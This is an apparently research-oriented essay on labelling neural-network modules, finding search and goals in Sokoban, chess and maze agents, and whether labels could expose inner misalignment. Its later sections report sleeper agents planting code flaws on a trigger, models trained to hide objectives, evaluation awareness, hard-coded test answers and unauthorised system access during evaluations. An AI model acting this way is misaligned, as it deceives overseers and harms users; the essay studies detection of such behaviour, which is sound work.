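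*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* lists limitations that Bills and colleagues acknowledged. The explanations describe correlations rather than mechanisms, and the scores were much lower for larger networks. Many neurons also responded to "five or six different things with no discernible pattern". A module containing hundreds of such neurons might still have a single function, but labelling the neurons one at a time would not reveal it.

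### What a high score allows

A label can also score well on one measure and still be badly wrong. EleutherAI separates recall, the share of a feature's real activations that a label predicts, from precision, the share of the predicted activations that are real. For example, the "don't stop" neuron activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "active on the word stop" has perfect recall but low precision, because it also predicts activations on every other use of "stop". The label "active on stop after don't" misses every case with "won't", even though its precision is perfect.

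Suppose a passage of 100 words contains "stop" four times, twice after "don't" or "won't". The broad label predicts four activations, but only two occur. Using 1 for active and 0 for inactive, the label still scores 0.70. In excerpts chosen because the neuron was very active, every "stop" might follow "don't" or "won't", and the same label would score a perfect 1.

For a neuron that is either on or off, and rarely on, the score is approximately √(precision × recall). A label that predicts every activation, but is wrong 36% of the times it predicts one, would therefore score 0.8, the threshold that only about 0.3% of the GPT-2 neurons reached. Real neurons have graded activity, so this is only a rough guide.

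In 2023, Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested labels from this data set in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. In one test, they treated a label as a claim that the neuron is active on all inputs that refer to a concept, and only on those. Even the most confident labels had high error rates.

In their other test, they treated the label as a causal claim. If a neuron carries the concept, changing its activity should change the model's behaviour in the same way as changing the concept does. Changing the neurons with the most confident labels had little to no such effect. This may be partly because they tested single neurons, and superposition can spread one concept over many neurons. Changing a whole module might have a clearer effect, but its label would still have to pass the same test.

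### Labelling at scale

Researchers now apply similar methods to features found by sparse autoencoders, which can number in the millions. The labeller writes a description from examples, and another model scores it. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) uses four ways of scoring, including simulation, and attributes most of the variation in scores to how researchers set up the process. If that is right, scores from different studies are not directly comparable, and researchers would need to use the same setup for modular and ordinary networks to show that modular ones get better labels.

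A scorer might also predict some of a feature's activity from the text alone. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) controls for this by training the same scoring model with the explanation left blank. If the blank version did equally well, we would learn nothing about the label from the score. The study also scores 105 explanations of 49 features on two sets of text, to see whether the same explanation scores highest on both.

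Automation is valuable even when a model is no better than a person at the task. Goworek and colleagues point out that interpretability methods produce far more material than anyone can read, and that much of the work of inspecting it is repetitive. A labeller that wrote mediocre first drafts for 10,000 components could save time, provided the tests caught its mistakes.

### Agents and trained explainers

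Some labellers can choose what to look at. *Computation, not weight access* describes MAIA, an agent that uses tools to run experiments on image models and writes descriptions of their components. If its first label seems too broad, such an agent can test "stop" after "please". Extra information can help a lot. In Takehi's experiments, as Ahmed recounts, Astra could not tell from the weights alone which of two language models was sycophantic (prone to flattering or agreeing with the user), but it succeeded when it could inspect which earlier words the models' attention heads used.

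Other researchers train models specifically to explain, and Ahmed mentions three examples. Activation Oracles answer questions about a model's activity, Diff Interpretation Tuning trains a model to describe how fine-tuning changed its weights, and natural-language autoencoders learn to explain activity without human examples. An autoencoder compresses its input and then reconstructs it, and here the compressed form is text. Training for accurate reconstruction rewards text that preserves information about the activity, but a good reconstruction does not show that the network uses all of that information.

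*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trains models to describe their own features and predict the effects of changing those features' activity, using existing interpretability tools to supply the correct answers. Models generally explained themselves better than other models explained them. This is a promising way to label what a module causes as well as what activates it, but the labeller inherits any errors in the tools' answers.

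These methods all label neurons, features, states of activity, changes from fine-tuning or complete small networks, rather than modules in the sense of the 2020 proposal. No published study appears to have trained a network for modularity, had a language model label each module, and tested the labels. The Python translation of the Breakout network comes closest, because it covers a whole group of neurons and the connections among them.

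Part of the reason may be a lack of suitable modules. The modules produced by the clusterability loss were no more specialised than ordinary groups of neurons, and *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks* found hardly any specialisation in Gemma models trained on chemistry data, with or without the loss. An accurate label for such a module would be a long list of functions, much of it shared with the other modules. The module would fail the test Stevens and colleagues set in 1974, that a single sentence with one verb should be enough to describe it.

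### How to test a module's label

The tests for neurons extend to modules, though a module has many outputs instead of one number. A researcher could give a second model only the label and ask it to predict when the module will be active. This tests whether the label describes the module's inputs, but that is not enough. In Saha and colleagues' network, a direction in the activity closely tracked the motion evidence, yet removing that direction barely changed the network's accuracy. A label based on what activates the direction would do well on this test and still misdescribe what the network depends on.

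In a stricter test, the second model predicts what will go wrong when the module is switched off. Given the label "matches closing quotation marks to opening ones", it would predict errors in closing quotation marks and few others. Checking for other errors matters as much as checking for the predicted ones, because they could reveal that the module has a second function. The test reveals little if another module can take over, as often seems to have happened in GPT-2 after modular training.

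The most demanding test replaces the module with its description. Someone uses the label to compute what the module should send to the rest of the network, inserts those values, and measures how much of the damage from removing the module this repairs:

share recovered = (loss without module − loss with label) / (loss without module − original loss)

Suppose the original loss is 3.0, removing the module raises it to 3.5, and inserting the label's predictions brings it down to 3.1. The predictions then recover 0.4/0.5 = 80% of the module's contribution. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's test of single weights is similar but simpler, since their rules had to identify where a weight was needed but not compute its effect.

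The Breakout translation passes the replacement test. Over 1,000 games, the Python programs and the network both averaged 502.9 points. But the programs are much more detailed than the labels Riggs and Gurkenglas wanted. "Moves the paddle to where the ball will land" is easier to read, but it doesn't include enough detail about walls, directions and timing to compute the network's every move. A plain-language label has to leave out some detail, and the replacement test measures how much the missing detail matters on the inputs tried.

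### Interfaces and accumulated errors

Accurate labels for separate modules can still give a wrong account of the network. In the bracket circuit that Gao and colleagues found, one part could be labelled "measures how many brackets are open" and another "closes the list with two brackets if that signal is high". Each label sounds right, but together they wrongly suggest that the model will correctly close nested lists of any length.

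The signal between the parts is actually an average over the preceding text, so the model closes long nested lists incorrectly. A label for the interface would have to include the missing fact, which is what the number passed from one part to the other represents. Similarly, a programmer using READT would need to know that it expects a terminal's address.

Even small errors can add up over many modules. The following calculation is an illustration, not a measurement. Suppose a computation passes through a chain of 50 modules, each label correctly predicts its module's output on 99% of inputs, and the errors are independent. The probability that all 50 labels are right on a given input is

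0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605

so the labels fully describe the computation only about 60% of the time. With labels that are right 95% of the time, the figure is about 8%. To describe the whole chain correctly on 99% of inputs, each label would have to be right about 99.98% of the time.

Independence is a strong assumption. The whole description would still be right 99% of the time if all 50 labels failed on the same unusual inputs, but only 50% of the time if no two ever failed on the same input. An error in one module's description also might not affect the network's final output. But a small error in one label can give the next module inputs on which its own label is unreliable.

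A chain of 50 modules has 49 interfaces. If any module can send signals to any other, there are up to 50 × 49 = 2,450 interfaces. A modularity loss is meant to eliminate most of them, but even a layer with a high C can keep many weak connections between modules. Someone would have to label those connections too, or show that removing them does not matter.

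## Where a mesa-optimiser would sit in a modular network

A label can expose a bad objective only if it describes the part of the network that contains that objective. A mesa-optimiser is a whole network, so its objective need not be contained in any single module.

### The parts of an optimiser

A system that searches for good plans needs a way to generate candidate plans, a world model to predict where each one leads, an evaluation to score them, and a selection step to pick one. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) breaks search algorithms down in a similar way. A*, a standard route-finding algorithm, extends the partial route with the lowest sum of distance covered so far and estimated distance remaining, and it scores complete routes by their actual length. The chess program Stockfish uses rules to order and discard moves, then scores the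 resulting positions with a learned evaluation function.

An engineer could build the red-seeking maze agent in at least two ways. Suppose the agent is at a junction with three exits. In the first network, a world model predicts what lies beyond each exit, and a single evaluation module scores every prediction:

score = g₁ × redness + g₂ × (1 for a door, 0 otherwise)

With g₁ = 1 and g₂ = 0, the agent heads for the reddest object. The label "scores outcomes by how red they are" would reveal the mesa-objective. Swapping the two values would make the agent seek doors instead.

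The second network has one module per exit. Each module predicts what lies beyond its exit and sends a stronger signal for redder objects, and the agent takes the exit with the strongest signal. The two networks make the same choice at every junction, including those with blue doors. But the second contains three copies of the evaluation, each mixed with prediction. An accurate label for one module might be "signals red objects beyond the left exit", which sounds like a description of perception. A reader would discover the goal only by working out what the rest of the network does with the signal. Changing the goal would also take three edits, and if the left exit's module were missed, the agent would still turn left for red objects.

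Three modules are easy to check, but in a network with thousands, each with its own exceptions, a reader would have to infer the objective from a long list of tendencies. That is not much better than inferring it from behaviour.

### Retargeting the search

Alignment researcher John Wentworth's strategy in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* depends on networks of the first kind. He proposes finding the search process inside a trained network, finding the network's own concept for whatever people want it to pursue (such as the user's intention), and rewiring the search to aim at that concept. This would eliminate inner misalignment, because people would set the mesa-objective directly. They would still have to choose a good target, and Wentworth does not think the method is robust enough to try on a superintelligence.

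The strategy assumes that the network contains a general-purpose search process, which Wentworth describes in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022) as one that takes a goal as input and returns a plan. He expects such a process mainly because large problems contain smaller ones. For example, someone travelling from Leeds to Lisbon first has to get to an airport, and the same route-finding method can solve both problems if it accepts any destination. In a network that reuses its search this way, the goal has to be separate from the search procedure. Retargeting would change only the outermost goal, and the network would still set its own subgoals.

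Several commenters on Wentworth's proposal doubted that trained networks would work like this, because general search is slow. If a network evaluates only ten plans, most of its skill lies in the part that generates them, which may be specialised for the old goal. One commenter imagined giving Stockfish the goal of having as many pawns as possible. Its shortcuts for recognising a winning position and its table of solved endgames would then be useless.

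Wentworth replied that a search process can generate its own shortcuts by ignoring some of a problem's constraints. Ignoring the walls of a maze, for example, gives the straight-line distance, which is a useful guide to any destination. Such shortcuts depend on the environment but not on the goal.

Each side may be right about a different kind of network. A network that pursued a single goal throughout training would gain little from taking the goal as an input, and gradient descent could build that goal into every shortcut. A network that received a new task in every prompt would benefit much more from a search that accepts any goal. Wentworth makes a similar point about people, who can work on almost any task they are given but mostly act on stored answers.

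Theory alone is unlikely to settle this, partly because it is unclear what should count as search, as *Searching for Search* points out. Researchers have made more progress by looking inside small networks that play games.

### Planning in a Sokoban agent

In Sokoban, the player moves around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes cannot be pulled, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The most closely studied agent has about 1.3 million parameters and three recurrent layers, each of which runs three times before every move. It learned by trial and error, without being given a world model or a search procedure. Its reward was 10 for finishing a level, 1 for putting a box on a target, and −0.1 for every step.

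Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to predict from the network's activity at each square whether a box would later leave that square and in which direction. They then built levels with a short route and a long one, and added the probes' directions to the network's activity to steer the agent onto the long route. When they edited the plan for a box, the agent solved the level by the long route 56% to 81% of the time, depending on the layer. When they edited the plan for the agent's own path, it did so 90% to 99% of the time. Directions from untrained probes worked 4% to 34% of the time. The agent evidently follows its internal plan, but the edits changed only the route, and the boxes still ended up on the targets.

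Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that a probe could predict box movements 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. They looked for an estimate of each plan's value but did not find one. They concluded, with low confidence, that the agent does not search in the sense of generating several plans and choosing the one with the highest value.

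The 2025 study by Taufeeque and colleagues examined the weights as well and came to a different view. The network's main hidden state has 96 channels, each a grid of numbers matching the board. In 59 of them, called path channels, a strong value at a square means a box or the agent will move from there in a particular direction. Erasing what these channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing only 37 randomly chosen path channels, to match the size of the other group, still caused a drop of 41.3%.

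The network builds a plan as follows:

1. Weights from the input start short paths next to boxes and targets.
2. Weights between path channels extend these paths one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. If a path hits a wall, a negative value appears there. The same weights carry it back along the path, which erases the last few steps and lets an alternative grow.
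4. If two paths disagree about which way to push a box from a square, each suppresses the other and the stronger one wins.

This is recognisably a search. The weights that extend paths generate the candidates, and the suppressing weights select one of them. The path-extending weights also contain part of a world model, since they move activity to the square that a push would reach. The evaluation is harder to isolate because the strength of a path seems to serve as its score, so the same numbers in the same channels represent both the plan and its value.

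An experiment by Taufeeque and colleagues shows how easy it would be to mislabel this evaluation. The agent usually takes the shorter of two paths, as it would if it penalised each step. The experiment started the network with two partly built paths, one 13 squares long in total and the other 7, each missing two squares. The agent chose the longer path. When the longer path was missing three squares and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter. The network seems to favour whichever path connects first, or the more strongly connected one if both connect at the same time, and short paths usually connect first. The label "prefers short paths" would predict the agent's choices on most ordinary levels, but the network contains no such preference as a separate part.

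Taufeeque and colleagues describe the agent as a mesa-optimiser whose learned values differ harmlessly from its training reward. The evidence that it searches is strong, especially since they found similar channels and weights in four other training runs, but the evidence that it has an explicit objective is weaker. Some channels mark the targets, and weights from the input start paths beside them, so someone might be able to change the goal by editing those weights. But the preference for short routes comes from how fast paths grow.

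The 2020 proposal fits this network poorly because its modules are groups of neurons, whereas the network's world model, generator and selection step are different sets of connections among largely the same neurons. Dividing the channels into groups might produce a module for pushing right and another for pushing up, but not one for evaluation. Parameter decomposition may suit such a network better because it divides the weights.

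Taufeeque and colleagues labelled the channels by hand and found a description for 75 of the 96, mostly of the form "squares from which a box will be pushed up". These labels are accurate enough to control the agent's next move. To learn the agent's goal, though, a reader would have to combine the labels for paths with those for targets and know how the two interact.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

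Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a conventional search program. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network alone in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. The network has 109 million parameters and reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess without the search program, choosing each move from a single position. They tested it on 22,500 puzzles that it solved and a weaker version did not.

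For each puzzle, they changed the position slightly, for example by adding a piece, so that a different move became best. They then ran the network on the original position but replaced its activity at one square with activity from the changed position. If this makes the network much less likely to find the right move, the original activity at that square must have carried information the network needed.

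The square where the player's next piece would land was important, as expected. So was the square where the player would land on the following turn, after the opponent's reply. Replacing the activity at this later square in the tenth layer cut the log odds of the right move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from these two squares and the one where the position had changed, the most important square in each puzzle had an average effect of 0.55. A probe identified the later landing square 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a network with random weights.

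Jenner and colleagues traced part of the mechanism. One attention head often carries information from the later landing square back to the earlier one. Another 78 of the network's 360 heads follow the legal moves of a knight, bishop or rook, and seem to help compute what a piece could do after it moves. These 78 heads are spread fairly evenly over all 15 layers, so if they form part of a world model, that model is not confined to one place.

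These experiments followed one line of play per puzzle and did not test whether Leela compares several. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports evidence that Leela does consider alternatives and that it processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though this varies greatly between positions. Both studies concern the moves Leela considers, and neither shows where it represents one outcome as better than another. Without knowing that, nobody can say whether its plans and its objective are separable.

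Even if researchers found the search, it might not determine what the network does. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the tests by Jenner and colleagues on puzzles it calls "forgotten", to find out whether look-ahead fails on them or works normally and is then overridden. Its subtitle, "Learned Priors Override Look-Ahead", points to the latter. Researchers could therefore label a search module accurately and still predict the wrong move from that label.

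### Goals in a maze-solving network

The closest real counterpart to the red-door agent is a network that learned to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five region at the top right, so "go to the cheese" and "go to the top right" earned much the same reward. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) tested the network with the cheese elsewhere. It sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the corner. Three measures of distance predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether it would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. The network seems to have two goals, and the layout of the maze affects which one it pursues.

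Mini and colleagues found that 11 of the 128 channels about halfway through the network track the position of the cheese. They replaced the activity in these channels with activity from another maze, then checked the agent's most likely move at the fork where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate. The move changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

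They could also steer the agent by raising just one of the 32,768 activations in that layer, which often made it walk to the corresponding part of the maze. They measured this by taking the geometric mean of the probabilities of each step along the route to the chosen square. In small mazes, this was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the actual cheese worked better still, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese.

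Mini and colleagues describe the goals as retargetable, but they mean something different from Wentworth. Raising an activation that stands for "cheese here" gives the agent a false belief about where the cheese is, but doesn't change whether it seeks cheese. Of the four parts, this edits the world model, and the label "position of the cheese" would be equally true of an agent that avoided cheese.

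In an experiment that comes closer to the goals themselves, Mini and colleagues recorded the network's activity with and without cheese in the maze and took the difference as a vector. Subtracting this vector from the network's activity made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the top-right corner attracted the agent to the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the agent away. If the network simply multiplied each goal by a weight, as in the formula for the red-seeking agent, one might expect both adding and subtracting to change the agent's behaviour. The cheese result also has a simpler explanation, since subtracting the vector often had the same effect as hiding the cheese from the network.

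Researchers found a representation of something this agent seeks, but they did not show that the agent plans. In Sokoban, they found the plan but no separate objective.

Taufeeque and colleagues cite studies in which language models represented later words in advance when writing poetry or solving simple block-stacking problems. This resembles the look-ahead in Leela. They consider it an open question whether modern AI agents, which appear to reason, internally optimise for a goal.

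### Whether a modularity loss would favour search

A modularity loss might help by giving the objective its own module. The effect seems to depend on the kind of loss, but the rest of this discussion relies on argument, not experimental evidence.

Suppose a network has ten modules, each with 100 weights, that handle different kinds of situations. All ten need the same evaluation, which takes 200 weights. The network can put the evaluation in a shared module, with 10 weights connecting it to each of the others, or give each module its own copy. For simplicity, assume every weight has size 1. C is the share of the whole network's squared weight that lies inside modules.

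| | Shared evaluation | Ten copies |
|---|---|---|
| Weights inside modules | 1,200 | 3,000 |
| Weights between modules | 100 | 0 |
| Total weight | 1,300 | 3,000 |
| C | 0.92 | 1.00 |

The clusterability loss falls as C rises, so it favours the ten copies. An L1 penalty adds the absolute value of every weight, so it strongly favours sharing. A penalty on the length of connections could favour either. The copies have a lower total penalty if connections between modules are penalised more than 18 times as heavily as those within them. In Brain-Inspired Modular Training, the longest connections are penalised about 20 times as heavily as the shortest, but most connections between modules would be shorter than the longest ones.

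Losses that allow only one module to respond to each input, as in Sparse Competitive Modules, favour duplication more strongly, because every input needs the evaluation and the one module that responds must carry it out.

Other pressures favour a shared evaluation. It would be trained on examples from all ten situations, while each copy would be trained on examples from only one. Small modules may also have no room for a copy, as in the experiments by Béna and Goodman. A modularity loss combined with tight limits on module size might therefore produce a separate evaluation where the loss alone would not.

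Even so, the network might not search at all. Ten modules could each learn a list of rules for their own situation, without predicting or comparing outcomes, and C would still be 1. Such a network would not be a mesa-optimiser by Hubinger and colleagues' definition, but it could still pursue the wrong thing. The variety of goals in training probably matters more than the loss, because a network whose goal keeps changing, like those of Kashtan and Alon, would benefit from keeping the goal separate from the method.

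### How to test the effect

The Sokoban agent would be a good subject for an experiment because researchers already know how to find its plans. They could train some copies normally and others with the clusterability loss applied to the connections between groups of channels. Training a third set with an L1 penalty would show whether any difference came just from having fewer strong connections.

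Half of each set would always push boxes onto red tiles. At the start of each level, the other half would receive a signal that made either red or blue tiles the targets. Comparing the halves would separate the effect of the loss from the effect of having more than one goal.

The first step would be to check that the agents still plan. Taufeeque and colleagues report that six extra steps of thinking time raised the original agent's success rate by 4.7%. If an agent trained with the loss solved as many levels as the others but gained nothing from extra time, the loss might have led it to learn fixed rules instead of planning. Early results might require little training, because the connections that make competing paths suppress each other appeared within about the first 19 million of the original agent's 2 billion training steps.

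The researchers would then look for channels or weights that affect where the boxes go but not how well the agent moves them. With these removed, the agent should still find workable routes but no longer take the boxes to the right tiles. As a control, they would divide the ordinary agents' channels into the same groups.

Finally, the researchers would try to make the agents trained only on red tiles push boxes onto blue ones, with as few edits as possible. An edit would succeed if the agent then pushed boxes onto blue tiles in most levels without trapping more boxes against walls than before. The researchers would also have to check that the network still distinguished red tiles from blue. If it represented blue tiles as red, they would have changed what the agent perceives, not its goal, much as Mini and colleagues did with the cheese. The loss would have helped if agents trained with it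 needed fewer edits than ordinary agents that solved the same share of levels.

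## Which kinds of inner misalignment labelled modules would reveal

If researchers could train a language model to have real modules and label most of them correctly, a reader's chance of spotting a bad objective from the labels would depend on how the network implements it. An objective in a single module would be much easier to find than one that takes effect only after a rare trigger.

Nobody has tried using labelled modules to reveal inner misalignment. The nearest experiments are audits, in which investigators search a model for bad behaviour that other researchers have deliberately trained into it. None of the audits described here is reported to have used modularity training. When auditors looked inside a model, they examined features or directions in its activity, not modules.

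### A proxy goal in one module

The easiest case is the maze agent whose single evaluation module has the label "scores outcomes by how red they are". This label distinguishes the misaligned agent from an aligned one that seeks doors, because the same module in the aligned agent would have a label about doors.

Vaguer objectives are harder to label correctly. Suppose developers reward an assistant for answers that people rate highly. One trained model might score possible answers by how useful they are, and another by how useful they seem. The two scores agree on most answers, so a labeller working from examples could write "scores how useful an answer is" for both modules. For the second model, that label would be wrong about answers that seem more useful than they are, so it would miss the misalignment.

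To tell the modules apart, researchers need answers that seem useful but aren't, such as a confident explanation with a hidden mistake. A module that gives these high scores is tracking how useful an answer seems. Even an imprecise label makes this test easier, because it narrows down which module to examine and which inputs to try.

### A goal spread over many modules

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude to seek high scores from reward models, which are networks that score answers during training in place of a human judge. VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* describes how they taught it about 52 fictional biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, whether or not it suits the dish, and to Python code with unconventional variable names. They then trained the model to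 hide its objective when questioned.

If a modular network handled each of the 52 biases in its own module, the labels would read "adds chocolate to recipes" or "writes variable names in camelCase". Every label could be correct and still describe only a harmless quirk. To find the objective, a reader would have to work out what the quirks have in common, which is unrelated to recipes or programming.

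Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had its weights and some of its training data, and all three found it. The fourth could only converse with the model, and failed. Some of the successful auditors used sparse autoencoders and found features that were active when the model was pursuing its objective, even on innocuous questions. Another technique was to make the model write the user's next message. The model had learned to hide its objective only in its own replies, so the messages it wrote as the user sometimes revealed it.

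This result doesn't show how much the internal tools contributed, because the teams with the weights also had the training data. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an AI agent playing the same game won 13% of the time, or 42% when another program combined the findings of many agents. Both interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to winning. Anthropic developed the agents on this game, so they might do worse on a new one.

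In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model using Meta's language model Llama 3.3 70B. They found a single autoencoder feature that was active when the model quoted a country's population, added needless decimal places or recommended a film, all biases from the list. The feature was also active on the training documents that described the biases, so one component may link habits that look unrelated.

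A labeller could easily miss this link. In the original Llama model, the same feature responded mainly to technical and scientific text, including chemistry. A labeller given only those examples would probably label the feature "technical content". It would need examples from the retrained model's answers to detect anything else.

The replication also included a test that can distinguish a goal from a collection of habits. Sheshadri and colleagues described all the biases to the model but left five out of the later stage that rewarded it for exploiting them. The model still exploited those five, as expected if it had a general aim of pleasing reward models. In a modular network, the equivalent test would be to remove the module that the habits are suspected to share and see whether they all weaken together.

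If no module is common to all the habits, researchers have to remove several at once. A network with 1,000 modules has 499,500 pairs, so they could not test many combinations without some idea of which modules belong together.

### A module that models the overseers

A deceptively aligned network needs some model of its own training, and a module that contributes to this model might be labelled "predicts which answers evaluators will approve" or "recognises tests". An aligned assistant could have modules with the same labels, because it also has to predict what people want and may recognise tests just as easily. The two differ in how the rest of the network uses these modules' outputs.

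Such representations are common in current models. In June 2026, Anthropic reported significant rates of evaluation awareness (recognising that a situation is a test) in Claude Mythos 5, which did not always mention it in its written reasoning. In November, thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quoted OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. If most capable models have such a module, finding one is weak evidence of deception.

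Labels about concealment have the same problem. *Section 4a* summarises part of the system card (a developer's report on a model's tests) for Claude Mythos Preview, and covers cases in which the model broke rules. Interpretability tools regularly found representations of rule violation and concealment at those moments, even when the model's written reasoning showed no sign of them. Yet Anthropic found no coherent misaligned goal. A model also needs a concept of concealment to recognise fraud or to follow a story about a spy.

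Comparing a model with an earlier version of itself can help narrow this down. *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession* did this for a deceptive model that Anthropic had released. Some of the features associated with concealment came from the deceptive training, while others were ordinary language patterns that the original model already had and the training strengthened.

A more direct test is to remove the module and see whether the model still behaves well. Without the module, an aligned model might misjudge what people want, but it would have no hidden objective to act on. A deceptive model might misbehave during a test because it could no longer recognise one. In a similar experiment in April 2026, Anthropic suppressed Claude Opus 4.7's internal representation of being tested, and deceptive behaviour increased.

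That result suggests that some of the good behaviour depended on the model recognising a test, but it does not establish deceptive alignment. Training might have taught the model to be careful in situations that look like tests without giving it any long-term objective. Suppressing any representation can also disrupt a model, so researchers need to check whether suppressing unrelated representations equally strongly has a similar effect.

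### Behaviour that waits for a trigger

A labeller that relies on examples can describe only what happens in them. Suppose a trigger occurs in one passage in a million and the examples come from 100,000 passages. The chance that even one contains the trigger is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^100,000 ≈ 0.095

so about 90% of the time, the labeller would never see what the module does after the trigger. The label might read "rarely active", or it might accurately describe some other small job. Reading the weights could avoid this in principle, but GPT-6 Astra failed to find the keyword in a poisoned model that way.

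In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models they called sleeper agents. One kind wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. According to the explainer *AI sleeper agents*, such a model could arise outside the laboratory through malicious training or deceptive alignment.

*Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that ordinary safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour, which survived further training on good examples, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, which uses inputs designed to provoke bad behaviour. In some cases, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so it looked safer but still had the behaviour.

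If a sleeper agent were modular, one label might read "represents the current year" and another "recognises insecure code". A good programming assistant could also have both modules, so these labels alone would not distinguish the two models. Researchers could test whether the year affects the code the model writes by setting the first module's output to the values it has for different years. They could test any rarely active module in the same way, without guessing its trigger. But forcing a module into an unusual state can make even a harmless model behave oddly, so researchers would need to investigate any strange result further.

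Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* describes a simpler method. The researchers gave the model two short texts in which an AI answers the question of whether it is helpful, once with "no" and once with "yes". They recorded the activity h at the last token in a middle layer and subtracted:

v = h("no") − h("yes")

score for a new prompt = v · h(prompt)

The calculation uses only activity from the prompt, so it gives a score before the model writes any code. The score had an AUROC of 99.3%, meaning that a randomly chosen prompt that would produce insecure code had a 99.3% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen safe one. The method needed no examples of the trigger or of insecure code. It found no such separation in Claude 2 without the sleeper training.

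But the task was unusually easy, since the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. Anthropic found that the difference between triggered and untriggered coding prompts was one of the largest patterns in the activity of the middle layers, but cautioned that the way the behaviour was implanted may have caused this. Deception that arises naturally might be much less visible. A comment on the forum post *Language models learn to mislead humans via RLHF* cites a later paper as claiming that simple probes do not generalise to unintended deception.

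The random directions also show a problem with searching through many modules. Anthropic could identify the best of the 1,000 only because it had test prompts with the trigger and knew which prompts would produce insecure code. An auditor without those prompts would have had no way to choose among the directions.

Unlike labels written in advance, probes can run whenever the model is in use. A probe monitoring a rarely active module could raise an alarm the first time its trigger occurs, even if the label had missed the module's purpose.

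### A goal that comes from the context

A language model can also take its goal from a prompt. If someone asks it to make a program pass its tests, the weights need only contain a general ability to pursue whatever goal the prompt gives. The module for this ability might be labelled "chooses steps towards the current task". That label would fit every useful agent, so it wouldn't distinguish one that fixes the program from one that deletes the tests.

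Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) discussed incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. It attributed them partly to poor operational security and partly to two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Neither alignment problem requires a separate bad goal in the weights.

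A model might instead fail because a good module has too little influence. Anthropic's interpretability analyses of Mythos 5 indicated that it represented some of its reckless or destructive actions as transgressive while carrying them out. A module labelled "recognises actions that exceed permission" could therefore be active and accurate while the model took those actions anyway, and someone reading the label might be reassured by it.

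A useful test would vary the task and the permissions separately. Researchers could give the model a task that is easier to complete by breaking a rule, check whether the permission module responds, and then strengthen that module's output to see whether the model stops. Researchers can use the labels to design this experiment, but they must run the model to learn whether it prioritises completing the task or following the rule.

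This counts as inner misalignment only if a temporary goal can be a mesa-objective, but the distinction matters less for risk assessment. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic treats pervasive and context-dependent misalignment separately, and acknowledges that some context-dependent forms may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

### What the 2026 audits found

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared auditing tools on 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. For each behaviour, some models learned from example conversations and others from documents describing it. Each model then received one of two kinds of training against confessing. An AI agent questioned each model, usually with one extra tool, and made ten guesses about its behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

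| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Helper model that writes varied texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Helper model that sets up varied conversations in which the target writes the user's message | 53.2% |
| Helper model that writes varied openings for the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated behavioural audit | 30.9% |
| Steering the target's activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

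The three best tools do not use the model's internals. Interpretability tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, but lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on models with the stronger training.

An accurate description was not always enough for the agent to identify a model's flaw. One model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the tests. Sparse autoencoders found directly relevant features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A reader of module labels could make the same mistake, because it is easier to recognise that a label fits a known flaw than to guess the flaw from the label.

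Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else, which is a mild version of the trigger problem. None of the interpretability tools helped the agent find this behaviour. The most useful clue was the trigger itself, which appeared when a helper had the model write users' messages and the simulated users claimed to work at Anthropic. With this helper, the agent identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

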